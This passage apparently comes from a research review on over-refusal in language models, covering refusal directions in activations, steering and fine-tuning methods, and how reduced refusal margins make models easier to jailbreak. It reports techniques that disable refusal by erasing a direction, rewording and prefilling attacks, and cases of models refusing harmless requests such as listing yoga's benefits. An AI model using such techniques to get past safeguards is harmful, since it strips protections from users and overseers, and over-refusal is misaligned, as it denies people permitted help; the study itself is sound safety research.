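where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering that prompt, and g_harmful is the average gradient from refusing harmful prompts. The margin rises if g_harmful is more closely aligned with refusing the pseudo-harmful prompt than with answering it. On average, this was the case in Llama 2 7B Chat.

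Another of their experiments shows that training on refusals and training on answers have opposing effects. They fine-tuned the same model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 pseudo-harmful prompts with answers. When they halved the weight of the harmful examples, the model answered 1 to 4 percentage points more of the pseudo-harmful prompts on four of five test sets, with no change on the fifth. But its share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 98% to 88% on one group of tests and from 96% to 86% on JailbreakBench. The ordinary examples may have caused part of this drop, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-harmful ones.

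Chen and colleagues' gradient comparisons also complicate the inference about compliance. The gradients for refusing harmful prompts were more similar to those for answering pseudo-harmful prompts than to those for answering ordinary ones. If that similarity is positive, a small training step towards answering a pseudo-harmful prompt makes a typical refusal of a harmful prompt slightly more likely. This could happen because GPT-4o wrote both the refusals and the answers used in training, so they share a style. The model might still become more willing to comply if the step raises the probability of a harmful answer more than that of a refusal. Testing this would require measuring the margin on harmful prompts, but Chen and colleagues measured it on pseudo-harmful ones.

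### How accurate is the formula?

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. If K changed a lot along the way, similarities measured at the start would be a poor guide to the result. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this kind of approximation, which treats K as fixed, on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). It often described fine-tuning well when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word, which resembles the model's pretraining task.

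More recent work suggests that K changes mostly in size. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that K changes during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial one. Training may then speed up or slow down without much change in which prompts affect each other. Ren found something similar for digits. After the first epochs, the size of K changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable.

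This stability isn't guaranteed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies often assumed that a model stays close to its starting point without measuring how close. It proposes adding a penalty that keeps the parameters near their original values. A developer who trains for a long time at a high learning rate without this penalty has less reason to trust the formula.

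Chen and colleagues used gradients to predict how one training step on 200 harmful prompts would change the margin on each of 200 pseudo-harmful prompts in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They then took the step and measured the changes. A condition that guarantees a predicted shift towards refusal held for 70% to 84% of the pseudo-harmful prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. But the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37.

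So the prediction gave only a little information about which prompts would change most, even for a single step. The worked example therefore illustrates the mechanism, but its percentages are not forecasts for any real model. Chen and colleagues also say their analysis doesn't show that harmful examples are the only cause of over-refusal.

### What the theory predicts

The first prediction is that compliance should spread more to harmful prompts that are more similar to the borderline training prompts. Prompts are similar in this sense when the model's answers to them depend on the same parameters, so comparing their wording may not be enough to judge similarity. For example, when Wang and colleagues put trigger words at the end of a prompt, compliance spread much less than when they scattered the same words. The theory can explain this if scattering the words made the prompts more similar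 to harmful ones in the model's gradients, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure K.

Dual-use requests are the extreme case. When two people send the same question with different intentions, the relative similarity is 1, so training the model to answer one person carries over fully to the other.

A larger change should also spread more to other requests, and the change is larger when the model initially refuses the training prompts more strongly. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose when they trained on prompts the model had initially refused more strongly.

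The theory also predicts less spread if the developer first teaches the model to separate pseudo-harmful prompts from toxic ones. Lu and colleagues did this before refusal training, using contrastive learning on 250 pseudo-harmful and 500 toxic prompts. This method pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds. Afterwards, the similarity K between pseudo-harmful and toxic prompts was much lower, while the other similarities changed only slightly. Refusal then spread less to pseudo-harmful prompts.

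The drop in K may be smaller on new prompts, because Lu and colleagues used all 250 of XSTest's pseudo-harmful prompts for the contrastive training and then measured K on prompts from the same set. Their proof that pushing representations apart must lower an upper bound on K also has a gap. They show that two quantities are both no larger than a third, then conclude that the first is no larger than the second, which doesn't follow. The experiments are therefore the only support for separating the prompts first.

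Those experiments concern the spread of refusal. To test the same idea for compliance, a researcher could measure the similarity K between borderline and harmful prompts, train the model to answer the borderline ones, and check whether refusal falls most on the harmful prompts that are most similar to them. Repeating the test on a model already trained to separate the two kinds of prompt would show whether separation reduces the spread of compliance too.

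## Where does the boundary between refusing and complying lie inside a model?

Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal state just before it replies. If borderline and harmful requests trigger refusal through the same internal signal, training that weakens the signal for borderline requests should also weaken it for harmful ones. If the signals are partly separate, a developer might be able to make the model refuse fewer borderline requests without making it answer more harmful ones.

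### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer adds to those numbers. In Llama 2 7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each token corresponds to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points at the end of the prompt matter most for refusal, because the model uses them to predict the first token of its reply.

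Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean of x(p) over harmful prompts − mean of x(p) over harmless prompts

Here x(p) is the list of activations for prompt p at one layer and one token position. Each combination of layer and position after the instruction gives a candidate for r. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

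To test whether the model actually uses this refusal direction, they edited the activations while the model was running:

removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Removal erases the part of the activations that lies along the direction. Addition moves a harmless prompt towards the average harmful one.

The team tried removing the direction and adding it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction removed, the models gave unsafe answers to many of the 100 harmful requests they had almost always refused before. With it added, they refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

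In this single-direction view, the refusal boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to r, and the model refuses every prompt on one side of it. A harmful prompt's refusal margin is its distance beyond that surface. If training moved all prompts back along r, the model would start answering borderline prompts first, but the margin of every harmful prompt would also shrink.

An important limitation for borderline requests is that the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. The difference between the averages could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Removing the direction also didn't always stop models from refusing. On HarmBench, Llama 2 7B without the direction complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one.

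### One direction or several?

Averaging produces only one direction for each layer and position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent instead. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful prompts and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The search also penalised directions whose removal changed the replies to harmless prompts.

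They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ … b_N such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

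Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the averaged direction, yet removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several. Each new one controlled refusal less well than the last, but still much better than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together got past refusal more often than removing the averaged direction.

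These results show that refusal has several parts, but not that borderline and harmful requests involve different parts. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because it used the same target replies for every direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that different directions allow separate control. It compares directions for 11 types of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons, because the request is unclear, or because the model can't do the task. The directions were distinct, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering the model by adding or subtracting any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that all the types share a core of internal features, and the features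 specific to each type mostly affect the style of the refusal.

### Do models refuse borderline and harmful requests in the same way?

The clearest evidence that borderline refusals are separable comes from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024). The researchers computed a false-refusal vector w from pseudo-harmful prompts in the same way that Arditi and colleagues had computed r from harmful ones. They then subtracted the part of w that lay along the refusal direction:

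w′ = w − (w · r̂) r̂

In Llama 2 7B Chat, removing the original vector w raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%. Removing w′ instead raised it only to 3.1%, while compliance with the hard subset of OR-Bench rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. The overlap between the two directions therefore caused nearly all of the increase in harmful compliance, and removing w′ kept most of the increase on borderline prompts.

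The result shows that a selective change is possible in this model, but the model need not have two separate refusal signals for this to happen. Because w′ is at right angles to r, erasing w′ can't change the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts along r. Fine-tuning can change that distance unless a developer adds a constraint to prevent it.

The separation also differed among the five models in the study. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same method to two models. In Llama 2 7B, it raised average compliance on five pseudo-harmful test sets from 61.5% to 86.4%, while the refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests barely changed, from 99.6% to 99.4%. In Gemma 7B, compliance rose by only 4 percentage points, and refusal of harmful requests fell by 3. The results also depended on which prompts were used to compute the vector. With a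 different set of pseudo-harmful prompts, compliance in Llama 2 7B rose only to 63.9%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Activations at the first position grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, while those at the second grouped them by whether the model went on to refuse.

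Harmless prompts that the model refused started out near other harmless prompts and ended up near refused ones. This suggests that a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

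A reader of the researchers' post about the work objected that the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, because "No" is an answer to the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making words that express refusal more likely. If so, it probably acts at a late step, close to the choice of words, and borderline and harmful refusals could share that step even if the model represents the requests differently earlier.

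In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals) with refusals of harmful ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The over-refusals came from harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The over-refusal direction varied between tasks, and the activations for over-refusals spread over more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests.

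A cosine of 0.41 may sound like evidence for mostly separate signals, but it could also arise if the signals were identical. The harmful-refusal direction runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, so it may contain a component u for refusal and a component h for harm. The over-refusal direction compares only harmless prompts, so it might contain u alone. If u and h are perpendicular, then

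cosine = ‖u‖ / √(‖u‖² + ‖h‖²)

which equals 0.41 when the harm component is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal component. Interventions are therefore more informative than angles.

Maskey and colleagues tried both removing the shared refusal direction and steering the model with a method that depends on the task.

| Requests refused | Before | Shared direction removed | Task-specific steering |
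|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Removing the shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests by more than it cut over-refusals. Task-specific steering removed more over-refusals and kept more refusals of harmful requests, but the model still lost more than half of the latter, so the method fell far short of separating the two. The main analysis used only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and Maskey and colleagues ran each test once. They found separate refusal directions again when they extended the work to 12 kinds of task and 3,725 prompts.

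A simple classifier could separate over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests as early as the model's first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have been detecting differences in wording, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

Overall, these studies suggest that models represent borderline and harmful requests differently, at least when the borderline requests are pseudo-harmful prompts, but that much of the process that then produces a refusal is the same for both.

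### How close are borderline prompts to the boundary?

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted the activations of harmless, harmful and over-refused prompts in several models. They took the last layer's activations at the final token and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. The three groups formed distinct clusters, and the over-refused prompts often lay near the boundary between the other two. Their positions also varied between languages.

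Their over-refused prompts came from the hard subset of OR-Bench, but many of the 80,000 prompts in the full set lay close to ordinary harmless ones, which fits the low refusal rates that Al Hasan and Biswas found. Training on such prompts would teach a model little about the boundary, because it already answers them.

Points that look close in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the other dimensions. The clusters may also partly reflect writing style, because a model wrote the OR-Bench prompts and the others came from a different study. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the final token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, so a borderline prompt could be near the boundary at that token even if the model had clearly represented it as harmless at an earlier one.

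Dabas and colleagues measured distance to the boundary more directly. For each pseudo-harmful prompt that Llama 2 7B refused, they subtracted increasing multiples of the refusal direction from the model's activations until it answered. Prompts that lay further along the direction tended to need a larger subtraction, with a correlation of 0.63. Position along the direction therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the size of the subtraction needed. The rest could come from other directions, error in the estimated direction, or the coarse steps between the multiples tried.

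If the boundary is the flat surface R · a = d, where R is the refusal direction and a is a prompt's activations, the smallest change that brings a prompt onto it is

Δa = [(d − R · a) / ‖R‖²] R

Dabas and colleagues report that a flat surface perfectly separated refused prompts from answered ones. This supports the picture less than it seems to, because when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, such a surface almost always exists no matter how the prompts are labeled.

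### Moving borderline prompts across the boundary

Dabas and colleagues turned this picture into a training method called ACTOR. It updates a single layer so that the activations of harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts move away from refusal, while those of harmful prompts move towards it. The size of each move depends on how far the prompt already lies along the refusal direction:

target = a − α × (part of a along R) for harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts

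target = a + α × (part of a along R) for harmful prompts

where α sets the overall strength. When the researchers instead moved every prompt by the same amount, the model broke down and produced nonsense.

Three models were trained on 100 pseudo-harmful prompts, 210 ordinary ones and the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI. The table shows each model's average compliance on five pseudo-harmful test sets and the share of AdvBench requests it refused.

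| Model | Pseudo-harmful answered, before | After | Harmful refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

In Llama 2 7B, compliance also rose from 76.0% to 93.7% on OKTest, which supplied none of the training prompts. All three models refused slightly fewer harmful requests. Of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the number not refused rose from about 2 to 5 in Llama 2 7B, from 0 to 2 in the 13B model and from about 31 to 39 in Gemma. The first two increases could easily be chance.

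Every ACTOR run also pushed the model towards refusing harmful prompts, so the results don't show that training on borderline prompts alone is safe. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, run for comparison, also left Llama 2 7B refusing 99.0% of AdvBench prompts, but it raised compliance on pseudo-harmful prompts less than ACTOR did, to 81.3%. The geometry may therefore explain ACTOR's larger gain in helpfulness, but not why the model stayed safe.

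Some of the gain may also be undesirable. Dabas and colleagues note that benchmarks differ on what counts as safe, and cite an OR-Bench request about illicit trading techniques that other developers might forbid. Llama 2 7B's compliance on the hard subset of OR-Bench rose from 29% to 76%, so it probably learned to answer some requests like this.

Compliance depended heavily on which layer was trained. Training layer 13 of Llama 2 7B produced the results in the table, while training layer 5 or 25 left compliance at about 61%. In this model, at least, refusal seems easiest to adjust in the middle layers, where activations best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

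### How refusal training creates the direction

Why would refusal depend on so few directions when harmful requests cover so many topics? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of the answer to the repetitive openings of refusals. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with token y, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the last layer's activations is

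g = ū − u_y

Here u_y is the vector that the model uses to score token y, and ū is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so towards u_y. If every refusal begins with the same word, training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt towards the same vector, whatever the topic.

Labunets measures how widely a set of pushes spreads with the stable rank, which is 1 when they all lie along one line and larger when they spread over several directions. For the target tokens alone, it equals

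stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token)

In Llama 2 7B Chat's replies to HEx-PHI, 96% begin with "I". If the same share of the training refusals did, the stable rank would be about 1.04. It would be 10 if the refusals were spread evenly over ten first tokens.

In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the activation changes from first-token training partly matched the refusal direction. When Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals with more varied openings, the changes spread over more directions, and removing a single averaged direction disabled refusal less effectively. These results come from one small model and may not hold for larger ones.

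Because refusals share openings, training a model to answer a borderline request pushes against a direction that refusals of harmful requests also depend on. This gives a geometric reason to expect some transfer. Chen and colleagues found similar gradients among refusals, which fits this account. More varied refusals might limit the spread of compliance, but Labunets tested only whether they make the direction harder to remove.

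### How fine-tuning changes the geometry

*RefusalGuard* tracks what happens to the refusal cone when fine-tuning weakens refusal. One of its measures compares the k dimensions of the cone before training, B₀, with those of a cone estimated again after t steps, B_t:

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀ B_t‖∗

The starred bars add up how closely the dimensions of the two cones match. Drift is 0 if the cones span the same dimensions and 1 if they are perpendicular. Another measure, interference, is the share of each change in activations that falls inside the original cone.

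After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on only 10 harmful examples, harmful prompts activated the original cone less strongly, the cone itself drifted, and interference increased. The attack success rate rose along with these changes. Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusal both by moving harmful prompts out of the refusing region and by moving the region itself.

To test whether protecting the cone preserves refusal, the researchers penalised changes inside it during training. The attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts was between 69% and 75% after standard LoRA training, and between 0.9% and 2.0% after a different kind of fine-tuning with the penalty. Accuracy on school maths problems was 76% with LoRA and 67% with the penalty.

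The protection was less complete than the attack success rate (ASR) suggests. On AdvBench, the protected model's ASR was 0.9%, but 21% of its replies received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 67% for LoRA.

These tests used harmful examples, which train the model directly against refusing. Borderline examples might change the cone less. But if the model refuses borderline prompts through the same cone, the penalty that protects the cone would also make it harder for the model to learn to answer them.

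A model's representation of harm seems more robust than its refusals. After Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the activations at the end of each instruction still clustered with those for harmful prompts. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found inside the models they damaged.

### What the geometry implies for transfer

As a simplified example, suppose a harmful prompt lies 6 units on the refusing side of its boundary and a borderline prompt lies 2 units on the refusing side of its own. Training moves every prompt 3 units along the over-refusal direction, so the model now answers the borderline one. The harmful prompt moves closer to its boundary by 3 times the cosine between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions, so the effect on it depends on how much those directions overlap.

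| Cosine between the directions | Margin left on the harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 (one shared direction) | 3.0 |
| 0.41 (as in Llama-3.1-8B) | 4.8 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 6.0 |

The model still refuses the plain harmful prompt in all three cases, but it loses half its margin in the case with one shared direction. The example assumes that training moves all prompts equally and that later layers don't mix the directions. Adding harmful prompts to the training data, as ACTOR does, can restore some of that margin.

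In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction varied between risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. They suggest that fine-tuning that acts on the shared refusal signal could therefore weaken refusal even in categories that the training data never mentions. They recommend training methods that work on the representation of harm itself. *HARC* (2026) follows a similar idea by training models to couple the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, though it aims to resist prompt-based attacks, not further fine-tuning.

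Most of this evidence relies on directions found by averaging, which describe how groups of prompts differ in a finished model. Training may change the model along other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find directions that induced refusal more effectively than the averaged ones, with fewer side effects. On XSTest, these directions also led to more refusals of harmful prompts at any given level of over-refusal. Averaging had therefore missed some of the structure that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which gives the objection some support.

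Labunets found a partial match between training updates and the refusal direction, which suggests that averaged directions capture only part of what training changes. The direction can also shift as the model learns, so a measurement taken before training may be out of date by the end. Dabas and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction at regular intervals during training.

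## Can a model keep refusing plain harmful requests and still become easier to jailbreak?

A model can lose much of its resistance to jailbreaks while still refusing almost every plain harmful request, because its refusal margin can shrink without disappearing. The margin is how far a harmful prompt lies past the boundary between answering and refusing. The model still refuses a plain request that lies just past the boundary, but a jailbreak can more easily move that request back across it. A test that contains only plain requests can therefore miss a large loss of margin.

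Jailbreaks seem to reduce a harmful prompt's activation along the refusal direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), six kinds of jailbreak all did so, by up to 83%.

### How a small loss becomes a large one

The log-odds example from earlier shows the size of the effect. Borderline training with a relative similarity of 0.3 lowered a model's refusal rate on a harmful prompt from 98% to 95%. Measured in log-odds, the margin m fell from 3.89 to 2.99. If a jailbreak then lowers the log-odds by j,

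refusal rate = 1 / (1 + e^(j − m))

The table compares the model before and after borderline training for jailbreaks of different strengths.

| Push from the jailbreak (j) | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain request) | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% |
| 4 | 47% | 27% |
| 6 | 11% | 5% |

The training lowered the margin by 0.9 in every row. This lowers the refusal rate by 3 percentage points on the plain request but by 14 points under a jailbreak with a push of 2. For a refusal rate p, a small change in log-odds changes the rate by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.02 at a refusal rate of 98% and 0.25 at 50%, so the drop is easiest to see when a jailbreak succeeds about half the time. Under a very strong jailbreak the drop is small again, because the model was already answering most requests.

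The larger drop on jailbroken prompts also takes fewer prompts to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier to compare models, a researcher would need about 600 plain prompts per model to reliably detect the fall from 98% to 95%, but only about 125 jailbroken prompts per model to detect the fall from 87% to 73%.

The example assumes that the jailbreak moves the prompt equally far before and after training. If training changes that distance, the loss could be larger or smaller.

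### Models with the same refusals can have different margins

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, looked for harmful replies that a model could have given but didn't. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to four small open-weight models, which refused all of them when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed the likeliest alternatives, at most two at each step, for eight tokens. A judge model labelled the resulting fragments, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones:

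H = Σ p(y | x), over harmful continuations y

This total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. An ordinary test would have given all four models a perfect score.

Mistral had the smallest margin on plain requests, but the Qwen models were slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks. With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates for each request, the total rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. The same template can evidently affect some models more than others, so even a precise measurement on plain requests can't replace a jailbreak test.

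The usual success rate didn't show these differences either. For a subset of 30 requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each combination of template and request. Three of the models gave at least one harmful reply to every request, so each had a success rate of 100%. The hidden probability still predicted which combinations would succeed more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Eight tokens may show that a model has begun to comply, but they are weak evidence of how much help the full reply would give.

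Refusal margins also vary between prompts within one model. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two GPT-4-series models refused in more than 94% of over 3,200 runs. Yet about a third of the prompts they normally refused were no longer refused after at least one small change that kept the meaning.

Refusal training on plain requests generalizes poorly to rewordings of them. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that trying 20 rewordings of each request raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap persisted in April 2026, with success rates across 31 frontier models of 3.8% on plain requests and about 55% on reworded ones.

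### Steering models to refuse less

The most direct evidence comes from *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, University of Maryland, 2026), which tests whether steering that reduces over-refusal also preserves refusal of harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak.

They tried five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector to the model's activations, as in the refusal-direction experiments. Two derive the vector from the difference between activations for good and bad replies, and the other two train it to make good replies more likely. Good replies included refusals of harmful prompts, to make the vector less likely to weaken such refusals. The fifth method is the selective erasure from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*.

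For the jailbreak test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, scored the replies. The table shows each model's scores before steering and its average scores across the five methods after steering.

| Model | Pseudo-harmful answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
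|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% to 91% | 97% to 93% | 55% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% to 92% | 88% to 88% | 60% to 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% to 95% | 95% to 90% | 92% to 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% to 76% | 92% to 96% | 60% to 46% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 16 percentage points on average. On plain requests it fell by only 1 point on average, and in some combinations it rose. The fall under jailbreaks was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 19 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé give this as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting score. Within each model, the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken jailbreak resistance most.

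For Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds of a safe reply fell by about 0.9 on plain requests and 1.0 on jailbroken ones, which roughly fits a shared loss of margin. A shared loss doesn't explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, where the log-odds rose by 0.7 on plain requests and fell by 0.6 under jailbreaks. These log-odds are only a rough guide because they are calculated from average scores, which ignore differences between prompts. But Gemma's opposite changes suggest that steering can affect replies to plain and jailbroken requests separately.

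Goyal and Daumé's explanation fits this. When they plotted the models' activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model answer harmless-looking requests would therefore also make it answer harmful requests with a jailbreak. Refusals of plain harmful requests in the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the activations for plain harmful requests lie away from those for jailbreaks.

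A second version of the experiment supports this account. Four of the methods used data that included refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers repeated them without those refusals. For three of the four, safety under jailbreaks fell by about 17 points on average with or without the refusals. The fourth lost less safety with the refusals included, but it also reduced over-refusal less.

Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position of each vector by how well it separated pseudo-harmful prompts from plain harmful ones, which probably made the results on plain harmful prompts look better. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a safety test made up of plain harmful requests would introduce the same bias.

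These results don't carry over directly to training. Four of the five steering methods add the same vector to the activations for every prompt, while fine-tuning can teach a model to treat prompts differently. Training methods that resemble steering still need the same test. For example, the refusal rates given earlier for ACTOR come from plain AdvBench requests, so ACTOR could still make a model easier to jailbreak.

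### Training models to resist jailbreaks

Conversely, strengthening a model against jailbreaks may make it refuse more harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both jailbreak resistance and refusals of harmless requests for eight training methods, including its own, on three models. It used black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send prompts, and white-box attacks, which use the model's internals. The table compares the original models with versions trained by negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from harmful replies, and by the paper's own method.

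| Model | Training | Black-box attack success | White-box attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 43.0% | 49.1% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 9.9% | 0.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Their own | 19.3% | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.3% | 12.1% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 4.4% | 0.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Their own | 12.8% | 4.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
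| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 13.7% | 1.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Their own | 22.7% | 11.4% | 14.8% |

In 19 of the 24 combinations of method and model, average attack success fell and over-refusal rose, and in one the reverse happened. Three combinations improved on both measures, but two of these were on Qwen2.5-7B, where the changes were tiny. The one clear improvement was the researchers' own method on Llama-3-8B, which cut over-refusal by 15 points and also made attacks less successful.

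The method trains the model to represent harmful exchanges differently, with less weight on the harmful prompts that most resemble the harmless ones it tends to refuse. It also uses training examples in which the refusal comes after the first few words of a harmful answer, which makes the model less likely to refuse from the first token.

To see what these two changes contribute, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran the same training without them. This comparison is closer to the question here, because it varies only the part that is meant to reduce over-refusal. They report attack success for two of the black-box test sets:

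- In Llama-3-8B, the changes lowered average over-refusal from 47% to 26%. Attack success rose from 6% to 8% on one set and stayed between 11% and 12% on the other.
- In Mistral-7B, they lowered over-refusal from 37% to 21%, but attack success rose from 4% to 14% on one set and from 11% to 23% on the other.

The same changes therefore barely reduce safety in one model but reduce it a lot in another. The researchers suggest that Llama-3-8B had more room to become less strict because it refused so readily at first.

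Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that training a model to resist jailbreaks can make it less helpful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of reworded harmful requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, attack success on new reworded requests fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, attack success fell to 24% and over-refusal rose only to 6%, so most of the protection came with little added over-refusal.

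### Evidence that borderline training need not weaken resistance

The best counter-evidence comes from *FalseReject*, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained small models on borderline prompts and then attacked the models. They fine-tuned pretrained models that had no safety training on 12,000 examples from Tulu-3, a general instruction dataset. A second copy of each also received 1,300 borderline prompts with answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the extra examples raised the share of useful replies to similar prompts from 66% to 99%.

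The researchers then attacked both copies with 200 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the pseudo-harmful examples. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for wording that gets past the model's refusals, and prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply.

| Model | GCG | Prefilling | AutoDAN, first version | AutoDAN, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
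| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5% to 45.5% | 33.5% to 27.5% | 79.0% to 75.5% | 87.0% to 84.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.5% to 46.0% | 40.0% to 31.5% | 87.5% to 86.5% | 91.0% to 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not tested | 49.0% to 48.5% | 84.0% to 79.5% | 86.0% to 79.0% |

Attack success fell in all 11 comparisons. Most of the drops are small for a test of 200 prompts, where the sampling error on a difference is about 5 points when attacks succeed half the time. But drops in all 11 are good evidence against a large loss of resistance to jailbreaks. The AutoDAN results are less informative because those attacks already succeeded so often that their success rate could not rise much.

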